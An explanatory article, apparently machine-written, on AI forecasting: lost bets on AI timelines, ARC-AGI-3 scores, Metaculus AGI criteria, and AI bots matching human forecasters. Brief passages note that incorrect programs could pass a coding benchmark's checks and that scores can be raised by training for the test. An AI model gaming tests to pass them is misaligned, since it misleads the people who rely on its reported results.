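| A training run using 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of hardware | Computing for the largest runs was doubling every six months, which would meet this in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
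| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had thought |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed, breaking nothing | Still thought the bet was right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles is not very far |

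Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on a deadline of January 1, 2030. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25 percent chance of winning the second bet to break even. Barnett expected to lose it but thought the odds made it worth taking.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, well before either deadline. Their decision looks sound. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had already passed 90 percent on a sample of the MATH problems in 2024. Around February 2025, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8 percent chance of winning the 2026 version. (Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events.)

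Barnett wrote on Manifold that his timelines had been too long, and that extending past trends would have shown he was likely to lose the bet. He had also relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard. The best earlier score, 6.9 percent, came from a version of GPT-2, an old, small model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. When Barnett later read the problems, he found many simple enough for an ordinary mathematics program to solve.

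The form of the bet also mattered. Suppose each of the seven events has a 20 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least two happen is

$$1 - 0.8^7 - 7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^6 \approx 42\%$$

If the events always happen together, the chance is only 20 percent. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but a dishwashing robot depends on other advances, so the true figure would lie in between. Someone offering such a bet has to estimate how the events are connected as well as how likely each one is.

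The driving condition may be harder than Barnett came to think. A "major mistake" included any error that required a person to step in to prevent a crash, a gross traffic violation or a failure to reach the destination. The standard covered all the weather and roads that people normally drive in. Average drivers in Waymo's cities are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so one major mistake per 100,000 miles is a demanding standard. Tesla also had to publish an error rate that included mistakes a person had prevented, so a car could meet the standard and still fail the condition if Tesla kept those figures private.

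Critics of the bet said it would prove little if few people accepted it. Someone who thinks dangerous AI has a 30 percent chance may not give even these easier milestones the 50 or 75 percent chance that the bets required. Helm-Burger stood to gain a third of his stake over almost eight years, less than 4 percent a year. People who expect a catastrophe also have little use for winnings after one. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky solved that problem in a separate bet, in which Caplan paid first and Yudkowsky pays him back with a profit if the world survives until 2030.

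After losing the bet, Barnett moved his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other obstacles to delay the transformation. The bet is strong evidence that he underestimated AI on benchmarks, but it did not test how quickly AI that does well on benchmarks would change the economy.

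### The sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3

Forecasts about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, could be checked within months. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, and this held true for six months, until GPT-6 Astra's result in September 2026.

Traders had also expected slow progress. Around May, the Manifold market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026* gave a 16 percent chance that a model would match the human baseline by the end of the year, and one trader put the chance below 1 percent. Another trader expected models to finish nearly all the games by December but score only 4 to 25 percent because they would waste actions.

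The question resolves according to ARC Prize's own evaluation, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 percent in November appears to satisfy it. However, that score came from the provider adapter, and no model had reached 100 percent on the standard harness. The question's terms did not include a rule on which harness counted.

Traders had also argued about the human baseline. One had played a game in 469 actions, fewer than the baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6 percent because the original rules capped the score for each level. ARC Prize's rule change in April then altered what the traders were betting on.

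In July, when the best reported score was 7.8 percent, Alberto wrote that extending the line on the chart would put scores near the maximum by the end of the year. This projection was right for scores that used a provider's own method, but standard scores remained further from the maximum. Alberto also thought that reaching 50 percent would depend more on the software around the model (the harness) than on a more intelligent model. OpenAI's experiment with two harness settings soon supported this.

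Extrapolating from past scores works only if one assumes the right kind of growth. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent about three months after GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent. Adding the same number of points every three months would give about 22 percent by the end of the year, which is within the trader's range. Multiplying by the same factor once more would give about 140 percent, which is above the maximum. Two scores are not enough to determine which method to use, and Brundage drew both a line and a curve in 2016 for the same reason.

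### Markets on "weakly general" AI and unfamiliar games

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the standard of a former chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize
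- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to
- beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified" enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. This rule excludes four specialised programs joined together.

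These conditions measure very different things, and the question resolves on the date the last one is met. A model could easily pass the mathematics section and still break the rule about training, since a system trained on much of the internet has probably read more than ten SAT exams. It might be able to learn Montezuma's Revenge, but the question stays open until somebody demonstrates this or its developers credibly say it can.

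The community's median date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved back and forth. It was once October 18, 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, where one trader bet against that date because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule. Around the end of 2024, the median was October 14, 2026, and in about June 2026 it was June 23, 2028. Later in 2026 it was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029.

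The forecast date moved later by more than a year and a half while AI improved quickly. Forecasters may have become more doubtful about the technology, but the criteria are a simpler explanation. As the other tasks became easy, the remaining uncertainty was increasingly about whether anyone would run the required tests. The median is therefore not simply a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

A Manifold question comes closer to testing general ability. Scott Alexander, who also scored the 2016 survey, asked whether in 2028 an AI will be able to play randomly selected computer games at human level without practice. According to Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer*, programmers may spend days, but not months, connecting the AI to a game. In more than half of games, the AI must then play at least as well as an amateur who is also new to the game, and improve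 at least about a tenth as fast.

Manifold's traders lowered the price from 65 percent in about January 2025 to 57 percent by about December, 51 percent in about March 2026 and 47 percent in April. Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander* showed 43 percent in about June. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 after that, so the price may have risen since.

Some of the fall probably reflects the shrinking time left, and some reflects doubts about real-time games. A game that runs at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, far less than most large models take to respond. One trader noted that the leader on the GameWorld test scored 21 percent, compared with 84 percent for people.

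Traders also disagree about what the question means:

- An "amateur" could be a seven-year-old or an adult who has spent thousands of hours on similar games.
- If "randomly selected" means any game sold on Steam, it could include many illustrated stories with hardly anything to play.
- The connecting software might show the AI only the screen, or it might list every enemy's position, which would make a shooting game much easier.
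- The question does not say whether the game may pause while the AI thinks.

Two traders with the same view of AI could reasonably bet differently, yes if they expect a generous ruling on all four and no if they expect a stricter one. The price therefore combines forecasts about AI and about the ruling.

Forecasters have been more cautious about single commercial games. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) also listed a median of May 2029 for an AI winning the puzzle game Portal 2 on its first run. The median was July 2036 for an AI reaching the main ending of another puzzle game, The Talos Principle, without being told that this was the goal. Only 18 people had forecast the first date and seven the second, so neither deserves much weight.

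### When AI would beat people at forecasting

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would outperform them at forecasting. The community median for the Metaculus question *When will an AI program be better than humans* was August 2032 before Metaculus annulled the question. The forecast on a related question was a 98 percent chance that an AI would beat professional forecasters in a tournament by 2030.

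In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, but a 95 percent chance that one would win before 2030. AI systems took the top two places in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The 15 percent forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.72, but events with a 15 percent chance should happen about one time in seven, and a contest of about 50 questions involves a lot of luck.

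A better comparison gives professional forecasters and bots the same questions and combines each group's answers. The professionals led by 20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of ten bots by 1.25 points a question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) put the professionals' lead at 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

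In the first four tournaments, in 2024 and 2025, the bots did not steadily improve relative to the professionals. Then most of the gap disappeared at once, which extending the earlier trend would not have predicted. Combining forecasts helped the bots, though. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. A Metaculus forecast with few participants had put the date for AI beating superforecasters at February 2028. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would have done since, so its comparison is less direct than those in the Metaculus tournaments.

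Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance affects such events so much that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. A tie between AI and these forecasters is consistent with this view, but it could also occur while AI was passing people on its way to much higher scores. Astral Codex Ten expected the answer to be fairly clear by July 2027 and decisive by July 2028.

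### Why forecasts miss

Vague wording hides some errors and makes others look worse. Ali Farhadi's 2019 expectation that Pictionary would outlast chess, Go and StarCraft as a research tool had no date and no test of when a game stops being useful, so nobody can say how wrong it was. But very exact wording can make the answer depend on whether a company publishes a figure or whether anyone tests AI on an old Atari game. A good forecasting question is about a result that people will measure anyway, such as the number of paid rides without anyone in the driver's seat.

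People who predict a service from a demonstration often underestimate the remaining work. The drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles. If serious mistakes happen at random, once every m miles on average, the chance of completing the trip without one is

$$e^{-2800/m}$$

The table compares one such trip with a day's work by a million taxis driving 100 miles each:

| Average miles between serious mistakes | Chance of a clean trip | Serious mistakes per day by a million taxis |
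| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 76% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 97% | 1,000 |

A car in the first row could produce a perfect video after about 16 attempts. A car in the second row would probably succeed on its first attempt, but a fleet of them would still make 10,000 serious mistakes a day. Musk's promise of a million taxis therefore required much greater reliability than his promise of a drive across the country.

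Rare situations slow the later improvements in a self-driving car's reliability. Suppose a car cannot handle 500 kinds of unusual event, and each kind happens once in 10 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 20,000 miles on average. Fixing 50 of them raises that distance only to about 22,000 miles, and reaching 100,000 miles takes 400 fixes. Engineers may also have to wait a long time to first see each kind. A forecaster who watched the car learn to handle ordinary traffic in two years could easily make the mistake of expecting the rest to take only another two.

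Benchmark scores often rise faster than forecasters expect, because laboratories work on the tests that people watch. The early score of 6.9 percent on MATH came from a small model that few people had tried to improve, and scores rose quickly with larger models and more effort. Forecasters who treated the low score as a measure of the problems' difficulty expected slower progress than occurred. Developers can also raise a score by training for the test, so a forecaster may be wrong about the score but right that the broader ability is still missing.

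Without that attention, forecast dates can keep moving later, as the surveyed researchers' dates for Angry Birds did. Metaculus (2024) later gave a median forecast of January 2026. Few customers would pay for a better Angry Birds player, so these dates depended partly on whether any laboratory would try to build one.
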